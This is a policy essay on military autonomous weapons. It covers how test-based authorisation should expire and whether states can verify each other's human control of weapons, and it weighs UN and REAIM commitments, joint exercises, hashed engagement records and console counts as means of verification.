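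Permission to use a system should lapse when the test evidence supporting it expires. Anyone who wants to keep using the system then has to order new tests or explain the delay, whereas without an expiry date it stays in use until somebody objects. Applied without exceptions, this rule could force a warship to switch off its missile defences during a war, so a senior official should be able to grant a short extension, with written reasons. Repeated extensions would show that the programme had stopped testing.

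Withdrawing a system also requires an alternative. A headquarters that once had 2,000 people working on targets and now has 20 can't quickly return to manual methods. If its software starts proposing the wrong buildings, the commander has to choose between using a faulty system and striking far fewer targets. Units should therefore practise working without the software, and their commanders should know how many targets the remaining staff can check properly by hand.

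## Whether one state can verify another's human control

A state that tests its own drone picks the software, the crew and the test range, and keeps the logs. A rival that wants to know whether people control the drone has only what it can see from outside and what the owner chooses to show. Governments have made several commitments about human control of military AI since 2023, but none allows outsiders to check compliance.

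### Why control is hard to see from outside

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that earlier nuclear agreements limited objects that satellites could photograph, such as missile silos and submarines under construction. Satellites cannot show whether a drone waits for its operator's approval. If the approval requirement is a software setting, a unit could demonstrate it to inspectors and turn it off after they leave. Lin thinks site visits would help little, because inspectors would have to read the code actually running on the computer, and a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose.

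Even if inspectors received the genuine code, they could not determine from it alone how much control humans exercise in practice. A drone may have an autonomous mode for use when an enemy jams its link, and inspectors who found that mode still would not know how often the unit uses it.

The definition of autonomous weapons under discussion at the UN is based on what a weapon can do. On 4 September 2026, the group of government experts that had discussed these weapons since 2024 under its latest mandate described them as systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a system's purpose and primary function don't matter. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the rules by calling its weapon a surveillance drone, but a software update can add the capability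 after an inspection.

The chair also drew much the same distinction as US policy, between targets that the attackers have picked and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Suppose one missile hits a tank in a column that its crew had picked out, while another hits a tank after its crew told it to attack any tank in the valley. The wreckage may look the same, and only each crew's own records could show what it had decided before launch.

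Networks of weapons and sensors add another difficulty, which Aurel Sari describes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). One sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third unit may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. Inspectors who examined only the launcher might find a well-designed approval screen but miss the computer that chose the target.

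Finally, inspection exposes secrets. To convince a rival that human operators control its drones, a state might have to reveal how the drones recognise targets and what makes them break off an attack. The rival could then build better decoys or imitate the signal that calls off an attack. Turkey's delegation told the UN group that nobody should read its report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

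### What states have promised

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. It says that states should test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and creates no body to check compliance. Lin observes that each state can define terms such as "responsible", "appropriate" and "auditable" for itself. A government that tests very little could therefore claim to be keeping its commitments, and nobody could prove otherwise.

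The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. At The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, not including China, endorsed a blueprint that committed them to further discussion of testing protocols and national oversight. The 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, produced a list of 20 principles, which include robust testing and, where security allows, sharing information about national oversight. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the list, and neither the United States nor China did.

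The UN talks could lead to binding law, so their wording matters more. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft as it stood that December, included several limits that a state could test on its own weapons. For instance, operators would be able to deactivate a weapon in time, and commanders would limit its area, duration and number of attacks. However, the draft introduced these measures, and testing itself, with "should". It encouraged states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews. It used "must" for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war, but each state would investigate its own incidents.

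The final negotiations weakened the text. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that negotiators deleted requirements for predictable systems and for human review before strikes. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The chair said the agreed text still required control and human judgment. Turkey stated for the record that it understood these words to create no new legal standard, and Russia said each state should decide the form of control for itself. If each state did so, an inspector would have no common standard to apply.

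On 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to hold further talks and develop rules within two years. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

| Commitment | Legal force | What it asks on testing | Who checks |
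|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | None | Rigorous testing within defined uses, throughout a system's life | Nobody |
| REAIM texts, 2023 to 2026 | None | Discussion of testing protocols (2024); robust testing (2026) | Nobody, though states may share information |
| UN experts' draft, December 2025 | None; a negotiating text | States "should" test, including with realistic simulations | Each state investigates its own incidents |
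| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Undecided for the future rules | Left to the negotiators | Left to the negotiators |

### Sharing test practices

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) is the most detailed international text on testing. It summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, who could not commit their governments, worked out over nearly two years of unofficial talks. Many would be familiar to a national test office, such as testing under conditions close to real use and treating human-machine teaming as an integral part of test design. Others concern relations between states. Governments would publish aspects of how they test, share lessons from systems in service, and consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" and which practices could go into a binding agreement.

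A government that publishes its test method shows that it knows how to test, but not that it does so. Publishing its pass marks and retest dates as well would be more useful. Suppose a government announces that it fields an armed drone only if operators can stop 95 of 100 wrongful attacks within 30 seconds. A rival can't check that figure, but after an incident it can ask for the date and result of the last trial. A refusal to answer wouldn't prove that the trial never happened, but it would give other governments a reason to doubt the announcement.

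States also have a selfish reason to help their rivals test well. If one navy's software mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker, it could start a war that neither side wanted. Sharing general test methods, such as how to seed errors in a trial, can reduce that risk without revealing where a particular weapon is weak. Test results are more sensitive and harder for outsiders to interpret. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has cautioned against the draft's reliance on "realistic simulations". The caution is reasonable because a foreign government can't compare the simulator with the real weapon.

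### Joint exercises

Allies could test each other's control quite thoroughly. A visiting team could plant wrong targets, cut the radio link without warning and time the operators' response. A coalition commander deciding whether to use another country's system, as in Schraagen's example, would learn far more from such tests than from an assurance that experts had tested the system.

Rivals would see much less, because the host picks the crew, the software version and the day. They would also see few trials. If observers watch operators stop five attacks out of five, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for the stop commands. An exercise can show that the stop control exists and has worked, but not what the same unit would do in a war. It may also introduce officers who will need to telephone each other in a crisis.

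### Tamper-evident records

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control after the event. States would keep a record of each engagement and use cryptography to prove that nobody had altered it. In a simple version, the control station stores the video the operator saw, the operator's commands and the time of each. Software calculates a hash of this record, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one pixel of the video. The state keeps the record secret but immediately deposits the hash with an international body. After a disputed strike, investigators ask for the record of that strike only, recalculate its hash and compare it with the deposited one.

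A match proves that the record has not changed since the state made the deposit. This avoids much of the secrecy problem, because the state discloses a single record and never shows its code. The times in the record could also show that an operator approved an attack two seconds after seeing the target.

The hash can't prove that the record was true to begin with. A state could program its control stations to record approvals that no one gave, and the hashes of those false records would still match. Quick deposits make it harder to write a false account of a strike that has gone wrong, because the state has only minutes to do it. But a separate deposit for every attack could let a rival count the attacks under way. A single daily deposit covering all the records would hide that number, but it would also give the state a whole day to alter them.

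A state might also omit some attacks from its records. If it omitted one engagement in ten, and investigators knew of 20 strikes from wreckage and witnesses, the chance that the records included all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the investigators would probably discover a gap. If they knew of only five strikes, they would find nothing missing 59% of the time. These figures assume that the state omits attacks at random, but a state that wanted to cheat would omit those it expected nobody to notice. It could also claim that the enemy had destroyed the control station and its records, and in a war that might be true.

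### Inspecting control stations and links

Inspectors can learn something from the equipment around a weapon without reading its code. They can count operators' consoles, measure the capacity of the radio links and time a stop command. Suppose a state has 600 armed drones and 50 consoles, and has promised that no operator will supervise more than four drones. Under that limit, its operators can supervise at most 200 drones at once. If all 600 are seen attacking together, either some operators are supervising more than four drones or at least 400 drones have no supervisor.

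Inspectors learn much less from the same count when the result is favourable. With 150 consoles, the state could supervise all 600 drones, but inspectors would not know whether it did, or whether the operators had time to think. A state could also move the same 50 vans between three bases ahead of the inspectors, so that the inspectors count them three times. Numbered seals or simultaneous visits would prevent this, but a state at war is unlikely to allow either.

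A state can monitor another's radio signals from outside without permission. A drone that keeps changing targets while its radio link is silent may be choosing them itself. However, many drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands without a radio signal.

Examining a captured weapon doesn't require the owner's consent either. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone it had examined contained a small computer suitable for recognising targets. If the software survives the crash, such evidence can help show whether a weapon meets a definition based on capability. It doesn't establish whether an operator was directing the drone on the day it came down.

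### Whether a rule needs full verification

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any other military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable". A government would also have to give up capabilities it might find useful. He therefore expects little from mutual agreements and advises states to reduce the risks of their own systems through self-restraint.

The argument is strongest for the case he has in mind, a state that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack. That state can't tolerate even one hidden violation, so it needs near certainty that its rival isn't cheating. Most autonomous weapons pose a smaller threat. If a rival secretly lets 50 drones choose their own targets, people may die unlawfully, but the opposing state will probably survive and can respond. It can therefore accept weaker verification, as long as large-scale cheating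 would eventually be discovered. Records and console counts might be enough for that.

Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that Western rules on meaningful human control are strategically defensible only if they come with verifiable international commitments, because a state that restrains itself alone takes on the disadvantages without the wider benefits. The worry is fair where speed decides the outcome, since an operator who needs 27 seconds may lose to a machine that needs two. But they treat human control mainly as a sacrifice. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. A crew that could have recognised the error would have served its own side, so a state has good reasons to keep that kind of control whatever its enemies do.

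Supporters of new rules can point to laws of war that nobody verifies. In 1995, states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness under the same UN convention through which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The ban has no inspectors, yet no state has openly used such a laser in war. Unverified rules can work through ordinary military routine, as lawyers refuse to approve a weapon, manuals forbid it, manufacturers lose interest in it, and officers know they could be tried for using it.

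Other cases are less encouraging. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which also lacks inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which had never joined. That ban lost support without anyone having to cheat, because it bound the states that felt threatened but not the one they feared. Küsters and Conradie warn of a similar problem.

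Autonomous weapons have more in common with the difficult cases than with blinding lasers. They may offer armies a large advantage, while the lasers offered only a modest one. Violations would also be harder to detect, because the victims of autonomous weapons look like those of any other weapon, whereas large numbers of blinded soldiers would be hard to hide. Negotiators who expect states to follow the new rules as readily as the laser ban are probably too optimistic.

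States can make verification easier by choosing rules whose violations leave evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) wants a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to confine other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. These would include tanks but not houses that soldiers happen to be using. Investigators could check a captured weapon's target list against such a rule, and wreckage in a residential street would give them a reason to start looking. Such evidence would be far less useful if the rule required only "context-appropriate" judgment.

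All 128 parties to the convention must agree to a rule, so any one of them can block it. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere. A treaty among willing states could be stricter and agreed faster, but without the United States, Russia and Israel it would mostly bind governments that already favour human control. Those governments could still use it to try out inspections and shared records on each other.

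A duty to keep tamper-evident records would require less of reluctant states in the UN talks than inspection would. The December 2025 draft already included a duty to investigate incidents, which is hard to fulfil without records. States could deposit hashes without handing over source code or training data. They could begin with weapons that already record their operators' video and commands, and agree in advance which kinds of incident would require them to open a record.
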